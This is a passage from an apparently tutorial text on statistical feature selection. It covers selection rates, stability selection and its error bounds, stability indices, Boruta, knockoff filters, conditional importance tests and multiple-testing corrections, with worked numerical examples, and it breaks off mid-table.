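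The selection rate also depends on the rule for selecting features. Suppose a feature's ranks in ten trials are 3, 7, 6, 4, 9, 6, 8, 2, 7 and 12. It is in the top 5 three times and in the top 10 nine times, so its rate is 0.3 under a top-5 rule and 0.9 under a top-10 rule. The rates of all the features add up to the average number of features selected per trial. A top-10 rule therefore produces an average rate of 0.5 on 20 columns of noise and 0.01 on 1,000 columns. A rule that keeps every feature scoring above a threshold doesn't fix the number selected, and may select none.

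### What each trial redraws

The meaning of a selection rate of 0.9 depends on what changes between trials. If only the seed changes, the feature is selected in nine of ten trainings on this particular table. If each trial uses a random subsample, it is selected in nine of ten subsamples of the table. If a simulation redraws the random errors, it is selected in nine of ten repetitions of the whole study. Only the last two designs give any information about sampling error, the chance that another sample from the same population would have given a different answer.

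In the 50-row version of the running example, X4 has a correlation of 0.99 with X1 but does not enter the formula. Suppose the rule picks whichever of the two gets the larger coefficient, so X1 is the right answer. Least squares makes no random choices, so 100 trials on one table with different seeds all return the same model, and one of the two features gets a rate of 1.0. As before, that feature is X4 in about one table in six. Drawing new noise for each trial therefore gives X4 a rate of about 0.17, which is the true chance of the mistake.

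Selection rates from subsamples fall in between. Suppose X4's coefficient happens to be 1 higher than X1's in the full table. Least squares on a random half of the rows will give X4 the larger coefficient about 70% of the time. An analyst can tell from a rate of 0.7 that the choice is unstable, but not from a rate of 1.0.

Subsample rates have two limits. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, point out that a rate from half-size subsamples estimates the chance of selection with half as many rows as the full table. In the example, X4 wins in about one in four fresh tables of 25 rows, compared with one in six tables of 50 rows. The subsamples also all come from one table, so adding more of them can't remove chance effects in that table. With 100 subsamples, the rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, which accounts only for the limited number of trials.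 The average rate over fresh tables of 25 rows is about 0.26.

### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned subsampling into a selection method with a guarantee. The analyst draws about 100 random subsamples, each with half the rows, runs any selection method on each, and keeps the features whose selection rate reaches a threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

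One demonstration of selection rates used 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements each, where the outcome was the rate of vitamin B2 production. Scrambling all but six of the genes across samples turned 4,082 columns into noise. In a single run of the lasso, three of the six intact genes stood out, and the other three were hard to tell from the scrambled ones. With the penalty that cross-validation recommended, the model included 14 scrambled genes. Selection rates over repeated trials made at least four of the six intact genes stand out.

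The guarantee limits the number of noise features that the method keeps. Let p be the number of features, q the average number selected from one subsample, and τ the threshold. Then

expected number of noise features kept ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)·p).

With p = 1,000, q = 20 and τ = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Lowering the threshold τ to 0.6 raises the bound to 2, and so does doubling q to 40 with τ at 0.9.

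1. Under the assumptions below, the method selects any given noise feature from one subsample with a probability of at most q/p = 0.02.
2. Split the table at random into two halves. They have no rows in common, so they are independent samples, and the chance that the method selects the feature from both is at most 0.02² = 0.0004.
3. If a feature's rate is 0.9, the method misses it in 10% of first halves and 10% of second halves. It therefore selects the feature from both halves in at least 80% of splits.
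4. That percentage is at most 0.04% on average, so the chance that it reaches 80% is at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005.
5. There are at most 1,000 noise features, so the expected number with a rate of 0.9 or more is at most 0.5.

Step 2 requires independent rows. Step 1 requires two further assumptions. The first is that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider harmless. The second is that the noise features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the chance of any combination being selected. Noise features are exchangeable if they are all independent, but may not be if one of them is correlated with a signal feature and the rest are not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption may not hold for real data. Still, in a test with two real feature tables and simulated outcomes, the number of false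 selections stayed close to the target.

Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions by drawing the subsamples in complementary pairs, each made up of two halves of the table with no rows in common. The original theorem also strictly applies only to an average over every possible half, and a table of 50 rows has about 126 trillion possible halves. The paired version holds for any number of pairs, even one.

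In exchange, the new bound limits a different quantity, the number of features in the final set that had a low chance of selection, whether or not they are noise. In the example, a feature has a low chance if the method selects it from a single subsample at most 2% of the time. On average, the final set contains at most 0.02/0.8 = 2.5% as many of these features as the selection from a single subsample does. The bound describes how the method behaves, so it does not limit the number of noise features that the method selects almost every time.

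The bound of 0.5 is also cautious. Shah and Samworth tighten it by assuming that the share of pairs in which both halves select a given feature has a single-peaked distribution, as it did in their simulations. With 50 pairs, the bound falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. *Nonparametric IPSS* (2024), a later variant, has a bound on the scale of q⁶/p⁵ instead of q²/p, which is far smaller when q is much smaller than p. It still needs subsamples of half the rows, because nobody has worked out how to adapt the proofs to other sizes.

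None of these bounds on false selections works at a threshold of 0.5 or below, where 2τ − 1 is zero or negative. This can be a problem in tables with many features, where even signal features may have rates below 0.5, as *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) notes. Shah and Samworth have a result for lower thresholds, but it bounds how many frequently selected features the method leaves out.

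### Reruns that change only the seed

The bound does not cover trials that reuse the same table, because step 2 of the proof fails. Such trials are not independent even when their seeds differ, because they share any accidental pattern in the table. For a method with no randomness of its own, the chance that two runs both select a given noise feature is 0.02, instead of the 0.0004 that independence would give. Each selected feature then has a rate of 1.0, and the expected number of noise features above the threshold could be as high as 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, forty times the bound. A neural network's training does depend on the seed, so its expected number would be below 20, but the theorem doesn't determine how far below.

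More reruns make the result more repeatable. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proves that a set chosen by combining M randomised runs on fixed data becomes stable as M grows. The result does not involve the number of rows, because the proof treats the data as given.

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) describe a method they call the Variable Weight Aggregation filter in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They train the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the seed. After each training run, a filter selects features by comparing each one with an artificial control column, known as a knockoff. The final set contains the features selected in at least half the runs. They chose ten runs because 20 and 50 gave almost the same results.

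The repeated runs used two versions of the filter, one based on the network's first layer of weights and one based on all the layers. A third method pools the runs of both versions and keeps features selected in at least a quarter of those runs. The table gives the power (the share of signal features found) for simulated yes/no outcomes with 100 normally distributed features.

| Signal features | First layer, no vote | First layer, vote | All layers, no vote | All layers, vote | Pooled vote |
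|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 33 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The target false discovery rate (the average false discovery proportion) was 0.1. All the voted sets in the table had a rate of 0.00, while the filters without a vote had rates of up to 0.15. Voting therefore removed false selections, but with the all-layer filter it also removed many signals that fell short of a majority.

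The gain for the first-layer filter is harder to interpret. If each of the ten signal features was selected in a majority of runs, the runs must have found at least half of them on average, but the power without voting is 0.32. The two figures therefore can't come from the same set of runs, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

With three outcome classes, the pooled vote's error rate exceeded the target in four of six settings, reaching 0.29 in one. It also exceeded the target in some settings with strongly skewed features. Liao and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about particular kinds of data, not as a guarantee. Stability selection's bound would not guarantee a low error rate even if the runs used subsamples, because the bound is infinite at a threshold of one half.

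They also applied the method to 569 breast cancer cases with 30 features, using a stricter target of 0.01. Networks trained on the seven features kept by the first-layer vote classified 98.25% of cases correctly, compared with 79.82% for the two features kept by the all-layer vote and 97.02% for the 21 kept by the pooled vote. Without a vote, the first-layer filter had selected 13 features, only three of which were among the seven kept by the first-layer vote. Nobody knows which of the 30 features are relevant, so accuracy is the only check on these selections.

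### How similar the chosen sets are

Rates describe features one at a time. Selection stability describes how similar the whole chosen sets are from trial to trial. The simplest measure is the Jaccard overlap of two sets, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in either. With more than two trials, the analyst averages it over all pairs. Suppose four trials choose three features each from a table of ten:

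- trial 1: A, B, C
- trial 2: A, B, D
- trial 3: A, B, C
- trial 4: A, C, E

Trials 1 and 2 share two features out of four, an overlap of 0.5. Trials 2 and 4 share one out of five, or 0.2. The average overlap over the six pairs of trials is 0.53.

This number would be the same if the table had only five features, although any two sets of three out of five must share at least one feature. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 existing measures and found that none met all five requirements they considered essential, one of which was a correction for chance. They proposed an index that does. For each feature with selection rate r over M trials, compute the variance r·(1 − r)·M/(M − 1). Then

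stability = 1 − (average variance over all features) / ((k/d)·(1 − k/d)),

where d is the number of features and k is the average number chosen. The denominator is the average variance expected if each trial picked its features at random. The index is 1 only if all the sets are identical, and it averages 0 for random choices.

In the example, A has a rate of 1 and a variance of 0. B and C have rates of 0.75, D and E have rates of 0.25, and all four have a variance of 0.25. The average variance over the ten features is 0.1, the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the index is 1 − 0.1/0.21 ≈ 0.52. The index would be 0.17 if the same sets came from five features and 0.67 if they came from 1,000.

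Nogueira and colleagues use a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Their formula for a 95% confidence interval gives about 0.29 to 0.76 for the four trials, so these trials can't show whether the method is poor or excellent. The formula is an approximation that improves with more trials, so this interval is rough.

Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, measured how small a change in the training data is enough to change the selected genes. They used seven gene datasets with 101 to 289 samples and 12,620 to 54,675 genes, and built training sets that differed from one another by an exact number of samples, from 1 to 20. Replacing a single sample could change the selected genes, while accuracy hardly changed. The stability of the selection fell fastest over the first few replacements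 and then levelled off.

They tuned four methods to select similar numbers of genes and averaged a chance-corrected stability index over all the amounts of change to the samples. Logistic regression with a lasso penalty scored between 0.70 and 0.95 on the seven datasets, and random forests scored between 0.23 and 0.51. The forests always used the same random seed, so the differences between their gene sets came from the changed samples. On the throat cancer data, logistic regression was the most stable method but also the least accurate.

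### Copies that split the vote

A strong signal can have a low selection rate because other columns carry the same information. In the earlier example, X4 is an exact copy of X1. Suppose the learner puts all the weight for their shared signal on X1 in half the trials and on X4 in the other half, and the rule picks the top two features. X2 then has a selection rate of 1.0, while X1 and X4 have rates of 0.5 each. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only X2, the weaker signal, and a model trained on X2 alone has a squared error 4 higher than the best model's. With four features in the table, the stability index is about 0.5, although every trial used the same information.

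Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that the lasso behaves this way with near-copies. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on a recorded feature. The table contains two noisy measurements of the hidden variable. As the number of rows grows and the measurement noise shrinks, each measurement's selection rate tends to 0.5 and the recorded feature's rate tends to 1, even though either measurement alone would predict the outcome better than that feature.

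Another simulation had 200 rows with ten measurements of the hidden variable, ten weak signals and 80 noise features. Many of the weak signals had higher selection rates than the measurements. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted new data worse than the lasso alone.

Their remedy is to sort the features into clusters and record the share of subsamples in which the method selects at least one member of each cluster. In the exact-copy example, the cluster of X1 and X4 has a rate of 1.0. Faletto and Bien show that Shah and Samworth's guarantee also holds for clusters. The analyst must know the clusters beforehand or estimate them from the correlations.

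Counting selections by cluster does not help if the learner splits the weight among the copies and the rule then rejects each one. For example, if every trial returned the model X1 + X4 + X2, each feature would have a permutation score of 2, and a rule that keeps scores above 3 would never select either copy. The analyst then has to score the cluster as a whole before applying the rule.

### The same wrong feature every time

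A feature can also have a high selection rate when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 200 rows and 200 features with the outcome X1 + X2 + noise. X1 and X2 are independent of each other, and the third feature has a correlation of ρ with both but is not in the formula. If ρ is above 0.5, the lasso always selects the third feature.

The lasso mistakenly selects the third feature because it penalizes coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients of X1 and X2 below 1 by some amount s, which leaves s·X1 + s·X2 unexplained. The covariance of this remainder with X1 is s, and its covariance with the third feature is 2ρs. At ρ = 0.6 that is 1.2s, so the third feature explains the remainder better than X1 or X2 does, and giving it a nonzero coefficient reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Every large enough subsample has nearly the same correlations,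 so the mistake recurs and the selection rate approaches 1. Running more trials or adding more rows does not correct it.

Stability selection's original bound does not apply here, because the third feature is not exchangeable with the other noise features. Shah and Samworth's bound applies, but it doesn't count the third feature as an error, because the lasso selects it so often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's solution is the randomised lasso, which increases the penalty on randomly chosen features in each trial. In some trials the higher penalty keeps the third feature out of the model, so its selection rate falls well below those of X1 and X2, which stay close to 1. In the vitamin B2 data, the randomised lasso raised the selection rates of all six intact genes above those of the scrambled ones. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses the same kind of feature by randomly perturbing the feature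 columns as well as subsampling the rows.

The importance score can also cause a repeated mistake. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) examines Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which a model could receive the features. In its example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 influences the outcome directly. Once X3 is known, the other two add nothing. Their Shapley values are still 0.33 for X1 and 0.83 for X2, compared with 1.83 for X3, because X1 and X2 are useful in the orders where they come before X3. These values have no sampling error, so a rule that keeps every clearly positive score would select all three features in nearly every trial on a large table. Those selection rates of 1.0 would mislead an analyst who wants to know what each feature adds to the others.

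## Deciding which scores are above noise level

A noise feature rarely scores exactly zero. In the running example, the decoy X3 got a coefficient of 0.11 by chance, and one shuffle of five held-out rows gave it a score of −0.042. With real data, the analyst doesn't know which features are noise, so a score of 0.03 is hard to interpret without a reference, which is the score a useless feature would get on the same table. Every reference goes with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the feature is useless, and a score well above the reference is evidence against that hypothesis.

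References for the noise level differ mainly in how they define a useless feature. The hard case for most of them is the correlated decoy X3, which has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 but does not appear in the formula.

### One random column

The easiest reference to set up is a column of random numbers, which the analyst adds to the table before training. Cardot, Tichenor and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy*, used one with a random forest that predicts how strongly a crystal's X-ray emission depends on direction. They divided each feature's permutation score by the random column's score. They treated a feature with a ratio near 1 as no better than noise and one with a ratio of 5 as five times as informative. The two features with the highest ratios measure how lopsided a metal atom's surroundings are.

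Dividing a feature's score by a random column's score gives an unstable ratio. On new rows, an independent random column has an expected score of zero, so any other score it gets is due to chance. In the five-row table, X1 averaged 5.24 over all possible shuffles, while single shuffles of X3 scored between −0.08 and 0.12. Dividing by 0.12 makes X1 look 44 times as important as noise, dividing by X3's average of 0.02 makes it look 262 times as important, and dividing by −0.08 gives a negative number. Subtracting the random column's score avoids this problem.

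One random column also sets a low threshold. An independent noise feature is as likely to score above it as below it, so on average ten of 20 such features will pass. The chance that the random column scores higher than all 20 is 1 in 21.

The null hypothesis is that the feature is unrelated to both the outcome and the other features. The correlated decoy isn't a signal, but the null hypothesis is still false for it because it is correlated with other features. Its average score is above zero under both least squares and a forest, so it tends to beat the random column.

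### Boruta

Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, set a stricter standard by building the noise reference from the features themselves. Their method, Boruta, gives every column a "shadow", a copy with its values shuffled across rows. A shadow keeps the original's scale, skew and number of distinct values. Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *Auditing automated research assessment*, point out that a forest model's importance scores are sensitive to such traits, so a column of bell-curve noise could be an unfair comparison.

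1. Add a shadow of every feature, with at least five shadows in total.
2. Train a random forest on the enlarged table. Score each column by its permutation importance on out-of-bag rows, divided by the spread of that importance across trees.
3. Record a win for every real feature that scores above the best shadow.
4. Test whether each undecided feature has won significantly more or less than half of its runs. Confirm the features that have won more and delete those that have won less.
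5. Replace the shadows with fresh ones and repeat until every feature has a verdict or the runs reach a limit.

Step 4 is a binomial test, the same calculation used to check whether a coin is fair. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more heads, a probability of about 0.02. This is the one-sided p-value of 15 wins in 20 runs, the chance of at least that many wins if the null hypothesis is true. Boruta's default cut-off is 0.01, according to *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013). Its test is two-sided, meaning it includes equally extreme results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value, so a feature needs 17 wins. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) also describes the Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for testing many features at once by dividing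 the cut-off by the number of features. With 12 features, the requirement rises to 18 wins.

An independent noise feature usually has much less than a 50% chance of outscoring every shadow. With ten shadows, for example, each of the eleven columns is equally likely to score highest, so the noise feature's chance is 1 in 11.

But the runs all use the same table, so they share every accidental match between a noise feature and the outcome and aren't independent. Suppose that all ten features in a table are noise and that a feature's score depends only on this accidental match. To win more than half of its runs, a feature needs a better match than the best of ten shadows typically has. A noise feature has about a 6.7% chance of this, because ten shadows all fall below that level about half the time (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Given enough runs, Boruta would therefore confirm 0.67 noise features on average.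 Randomness in the forests lowers this figure, but neither more runs nor the Bonferroni correction removes the effect of accidental matches in the table.

Kursa and Rudnicki illustrated Boruta on ozone measurements with 12 features. After 48 forests, it had confirmed nine features and rejected three. One of the rejected features beat the best shadow in six of the 48 forests, so an analyst who trained only one forest could have kept it. A shorter search left two features undecided, one of which the longer search confirmed.

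Boruta will tend to confirm the correlated decoy, because the decoy can stand in for X1 in the trees and its shuffled shadow can't. Shuffling a column breaks its links with the other features as well as with the outcome, so the null hypothesis is the same as for the random column. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes Boruta as a procedure that wraps around an existing importance score, in this case a marginal one, which doesn't hold the other features fixed.

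Some studies need every feature related to the outcome, including redundant ones, and Kursa and Rudnicki designed Boruta to find them. One of their test tables, Madelon, has 2,000 rows and 500 features. Five features determine the class, 15 are combinations of those five, and 480 are random. Boruta confirmed exactly the 20 non-random features, although five would be enough for prediction. Gouveia and colleagues chose Boruta for the same reason when they audited the official criteria for Brazilian research grants. They measured the same criteria over several time windows, which makes the columns correlated. The lasso might arbitrarily keep one window and drop the others, so being dropped would not show that a window was irrelevant.

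### Shuffling the outcome

Altmann and colleagues left the features alone and shuffled the outcome instead. They introduced the method in *Permutation importance* (2010) because forest scores favour categorical features with many categories. The analyst shuffles the outcome column, trains a new model, scores every feature, and repeats this S times. A feature's p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled tables in which it scores at least as high as in the real table) / (S + 1).

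Each feature's score is compared only with its own scores from the shuffled data, so any advantage from having many categories affects both sides of the comparison. The drawback is that the model must be retrained for every shuffle. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. In a table with 1,000 features, a Bonferroni correction lowers a cut-off of 0.05 to 0.00005, and reaching a p-value that small requires retraining the model at least 19,999 times.

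The null hypothesis is that the outcome has no connection with any feature. Scores computed under it can be a poor guide to how a noise feature behaves when other features carry signal. In the running example, the outcome has a variance of 6, of which random error contributes 1. After the shuffle, no feature explains any of the variance, so all 6 units act as random error. With 50 training rows and least squares, an independent noise feature has an average training score of about 0.04 in the original table but about 0.24 in the shuffled tables. A weak signal could easily score below 0.24.

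Whether the correlated decoy looks significant depends on the learner. Under least squares, the decoy's score comes from errors in the coefficients, which are larger in the shuffled tables, so the decoy doesn't stand out. In a forest, the decoy scores because trees use it as a substitute for X1, but X1 is no longer useful after the shuffle. Nicodemus and colleagues (2010) cite an earlier finding that correlation between features does not bias a forest's permutation scores when no feature matters. The shuffled tables therefore lack the inflation that correlation causes in the real table, and the decoy can look significant.

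### Knockoffs

A fair reference for the correlated decoy would have the same correlations as the decoy and no extra information about the outcome. Knockoffs are synthetic columns with these properties. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) states the null hypothesis that the outcome is independent of the feature once all the other features are known. For knockoffs to be valid, swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so that nobody could tell the two apart without seeing the outcome. The knockoffs must also add no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide, which is guaranteed if the analyst constructs them without looking at the outcome.

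In the running example, X3's knockoff must have a correlation of 0.9 with X1, just as X3 does. Liao and colleagues use a common recipe that gives every feature the same correlation with its own knockoff. Here that correlation is 0.8, because X1 and X3 are so similar that their knockoffs can't differ much from the original features. X2 is independent of the others, but its knockoff gets the same correlation, which makes its signal harder to detect.

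The analyst trains the model on the features and their knockoffs together, then computes W for each feature by subtracting its knockoff's importance from its own. For the lasso, importance can be the size of the coefficient. If a feature's null hypothesis is true, its W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are false positives. The table uses invented counts for 30 features.

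| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share, (1 + negatives) / positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 0.29 |

The filter picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate stays within the target. With a target of 0.2, it selects the ten features with W of at least 2. The false discovery rate is then at most 0.2.

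With a target of 0.1, the filter selects nothing from this table of three features. Because of the added 1 in the formula, it can select only ten or more features at that target, or none. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, list this need for many features among the method's shortcomings.

Knockoffs deal with the correlated decoy because X3 and its knockoff are equally correlated with X1, so any importance X3 could gain from that correlation, its knockoff could gain too. To build them, the analyst must know how the features relate to one another. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient procedure can construct useful knockoffs for every distribution, and their own knockoffs for 13,064 genes took about 49 hours to generate. Like conditional scores, a perfect knockoff filter would reject both X1 and an exact copy of it.

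### Repeating the knockoffs

Knockoffs are random draws, so two runs on the same table can select different features. Geneticists had run the filter many times and reported how often it selected each variant, but they had no guarantee for the list of variants above a given frequency. Ren and colleagues provided a guarantee for a procedure that generates many sets of knockoffs, runs the filter with each set, and keeps the features selected in at least half of the runs.

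If each run selects at most v noise features on average, the selection rates of all the noise features add up to at most v on average. Each noise feature with a rate of one half or more contributes at least 0.5 to that total, so the final set contains at most 2v of them on average. With 31 sets of knockoffs, the bound falls to v if a noise feature's higher selection counts are never more likely than its lower ones.

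The bound for repeated knockoff runs covers reruns on a single table, unlike the bound for stability selection, because each knockoff run already has error control and the repetition only has to remove the randomness of the knockoffs. Each run also uses all the rows, whereas stability selection uses half of them. The selection rate here describes only how a feature's selection varies with the random draw of knockoffs.

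The guarantee limits the expected number of false selections, not their share of the final set. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, say that it appears impossible to prove a direct bound on the false discovery rate for the frequency rule. Their alternative gives each feature a weight in each run, known as an e-value. The weight is 0 if the run didn't select the feature. Otherwise it is the total number of features divided by 1 plus the number of large negative W values. The method averages the weights over runs, then keeps the top k features if each has an average of at least

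(total number of features) / (target × k).

This restores control of the false discovery rate but can reduce power. Suppose there are 100 features, a target of 0.1, and ten runs without any large negative values, so that each selection gets a weight of 100. If the same ten features are selected in every run, each needs an average weight of 100 and has exactly that. If one of them is missing from a single run, its average drops to 90. The other nine then need 111 but still have 100, so the method selects nothing. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* attributes the loss of power to this effect, in which averaging lowers weights that had no margin above the threshold.

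Ren and Barber let the analyst set a separate target for the individual runs, which can let a feature pass even if some runs don't select it. If each run uses a target of 0.05 and selects the same 20 features, the final threshold is 50. At that threshold, a feature selected in only half of the runs would pass. Newer constructions also need repeated runs. *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) builds each knockoff separately, which is more flexible, but the result still depends on random draws, so it also uses the frequency rule to stabilise the result.

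### Testing one fitted model

Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact (CPI) gives an interval for a single feature, which the knockoff filter doesn't, and it works with any fitted model and loss. The analyst trains a model on the original features, then replaces one column of the test rows with its knockoff and records how much each row's loss changes. The average change is the CPI. Because each row has a loss before and after the replacement, the analyst can use a paired t-test, which divides the CPI by its standard error.

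X3 in the five-row table is a small example. Because X3 is independent there, a shuffled column is a valid substitute for its knockoff. The changes in squared error are 0.090, 0.176, −0.105, −0.038 and −0.331. They average −0.042 with a standard error of 0.087, so there is no evidence that X3 helps.

For small samples, Watson and Wright use Fisher's exact test instead. If the feature has no effect on any row's loss, each change was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five changes have 32 possible sign patterns, and 22 of them give an average at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 22/32, or about 0.69. The smallest p-value that five rows could produce is 1/32, or about 0.03.

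The null hypothesis is that the fitted model predicts no better with the real column than with the knockoff. This is true for the correlated decoy, X3, whatever the model has learned. The outcome doesn't depend on X3 once X1 is known, so rows with the knockoff have the same distribution as real rows, and the model's expected loss is the same on both.

The test can also miss a relevant feature if a poor model fails to use it. In the Boston Housing data, the share of homes built before 1940 significantly improved the predictions of a support vector machine but had roughly no effect on those of a linear model. Watson and Wright suspect that an interaction with the number of rooms explains the difference. They also warn that the test's error rate isn't guaranteed if the knockoffs are badly made.

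Researchers disagree about whether the t-test is valid. In Watson and Wright's simulations, which used 1,000 rows, it kept false positives at the intended level for all four learners. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) objects that the bell-curve approximation behind the test breaks down when the null hypothesis is true, because the model stops using the noise feature as training improves, so the changes in loss and their variance shrink towards zero. The simulations don't resolve this theoretical objection for other sample sizes and models.

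*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) tests a feature without knockoffs or a t-test. It masks the feature by replacing it in every test row with one neutral value, such as its training average, and counts the rows in which the loss rises. The null hypothesis is that the median change in the fitted model's loss is zero or less. If so, masking raises the loss in any given row with probability at most one half, and the coin-tossing calculation applies again. With 1,000 test rows and a cut-off of 0.05, 527 rises are enough to reject the null hypothesis. The p-values are exact if the test rows are independent, whatever the model and the distribution of the data.

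In the running example, suppose the features and the random error all follow bell curves. Under the best model, masking X1 raises the squared error in 75% of rows and masking X2 does so in 65%, so both easily pass a test on the median. But such a test can miss a feature that matters a great deal in a few cases. If a feature matters for only a tenth of patients, masking it leaves the typical patient's loss unchanged.

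AICO can also flag the correlated decoy, X3, and for this target it would be right to do so, because the fitted model can benefit from X3 even though the outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose training returned 1.90·X1 + 1.08·X2 + 0.11·X3. The X3 term again makes up for part of X1's shortfall, so masking X3 raises the loss in about 51.1% of rows. The test would rarely detect this with a thousand test rows, but almost certainly would with 500,000, the number Giesecke and colleagues used in their main simulation. Their training set had a million rows, which leaves very little of this kind of error, and the test flagged none of the irrelevant features in ten repetitions. They also note that masked rows can be unlike any real row, and suggest choosing the neutral value from similar cases to reduce extrapolation.

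### Testing the data without a split

CPI and AICO both need test rows held out of training, which is a drawback when rows are scarce. The semi-knockoff test of Reyero Lobo and colleagues uses every row for both training and testing. It creates two synthetic versions of the feature instead of comparing the real column with a synthetic one.

1. Redraw the feature as in conditional permutation, by adding shuffled residuals to predictions from the other features.
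2. Predict the feature from the other features and the outcome, and again add a shuffled residual.
3. Run the fitted model on both versions and compare the losses row by row, using a test that depends only on signs or ranks.

The null hypothesis is the same as for knockoffs, so the test is about the data rather than the model. If the null hypothesis is true, knowing the outcome doesn't help to predict the feature, and the two versions have the same distribution. Neither version contains the real column, which the model may have memorised. For X1 in the running example, the best model has an average squared error of 9 with the first version and 1 with the second. For X3, the error is 1 with both versions, whether or not X3 is correlated with X1.

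The guarantee is exact only if the two prediction rules in steps 1 and 2 are exactly right. For estimated rules, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two versions become similar as rows accumulate, but part of their argument for error control is a conjecture. They tried the hard case, with 300 rows, a neural network, and a null feature correlated at about 0.89 with the only signal, and the test kept false positives under control.

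### Intervals over retrained models

None of these tests covers a learner, because each uses a single fitted model or only the data. To estimate how much a learner relies on a feature, the analyst can retrain on K random subsamples, score each model on the rows left out, and average the K scores. The usual standard error, √(s²/K), where s² is the variance of the scores, is too small because the subsamples share most of their rows. Molnar and colleagues adopted a correction that Nadeau and Bengio had devised for comparing learners:

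corrected standard error = √((1/K + c)·s²), where c = test rows / training rows.

With 15 subsamples and an 80/20 split, 1/K is 0.067 and c is 0.25, so the corrected interval is 2.2 times as wide as the uncorrected one. With 100 subsamples, it is 5.1 times as wide. Retraining more times shrinks the uncorrected interval toward zero, but not the corrected one.

Burk and colleagues report that 10 to 15 subsamples or bootstrap samples were recommended for permutation importance, and that a later recommendation was 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows used for training. Their software warns users who choose fewer than ten. The variance correction is valid only under strong assumptions that often fail in practice, but *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that it still improves the estimate.

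The corresponding null hypothesis is that the learner's average importance for the feature is zero. This is false for the correlated decoy, X3, under ordinary permutation. Its average score is small but positive, so a narrow enough interval will exclude zero. That result is correct about the learner, but it isn't evidence that X3 matters in the data.

### Testing many features at once

A p-value cut-off of 0.05 lets through about one noise feature in 20, so a table with 100 of them will produce about five false findings. Burk and colleagues distinguish two remedies. The first limits the chance of making any false selection, which suits a study meant to confirm a finding. The Bonferroni correction does this, and so does Holm's version, which relaxes the cut-off slightly after each selection. The second limits the false discovery rate, which is often enough for exploration. The Benjamini–Hochberg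 procedure does this by sorting the p-values of m features, finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × target / m, and selecting the k features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose five of ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. Without correction, the first five pass at 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/10 = 0.02, but the fifth, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.025. Bonferroni and Holm keep only the first. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid however the p-values depend on one another, also keeps only the first. Correlated features tend to have dependent p-values, which can justify using this stricter procedure.

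A correction protects only against chance results, so it won't reliably remove the correlated decoy when the test's reference is a column unrelated to everything else.

Testing whole groups of features reduces the number of tests and avoids penalising features that duplicate others in their group. Watson and Wright used CPI on 94 breast tumour samples to test 2,609 sets of related genes for a connection with an aggressive subtype. A plain cut-off of 0.05 would have selected about 130 sets even if none had mattered. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the same level, they selected 660, of which about 33 should be false positives if the procedure's assumptions hold.

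## Averaging importance scores or explaining an averaged model

An analyst who has trained B models has B importance scores for each feature and usually wants to report one. The obvious choice is to average them. Another is to average the models' predictions, forming a single model called an ensemble, and then score each feature for that ensemble. The two methods can rank features differently, and researchers disagree about which is better.

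### Two models and their ensemble

In the table where X4 is an exact copy of X1, two training runs could return the models 2·X1 + X2 and 2·X4 + X2. Averaging their predictions gives the ensemble X1 + X4 + X2. The permutation scores are as follows.

| | X1 | X4 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 + X2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
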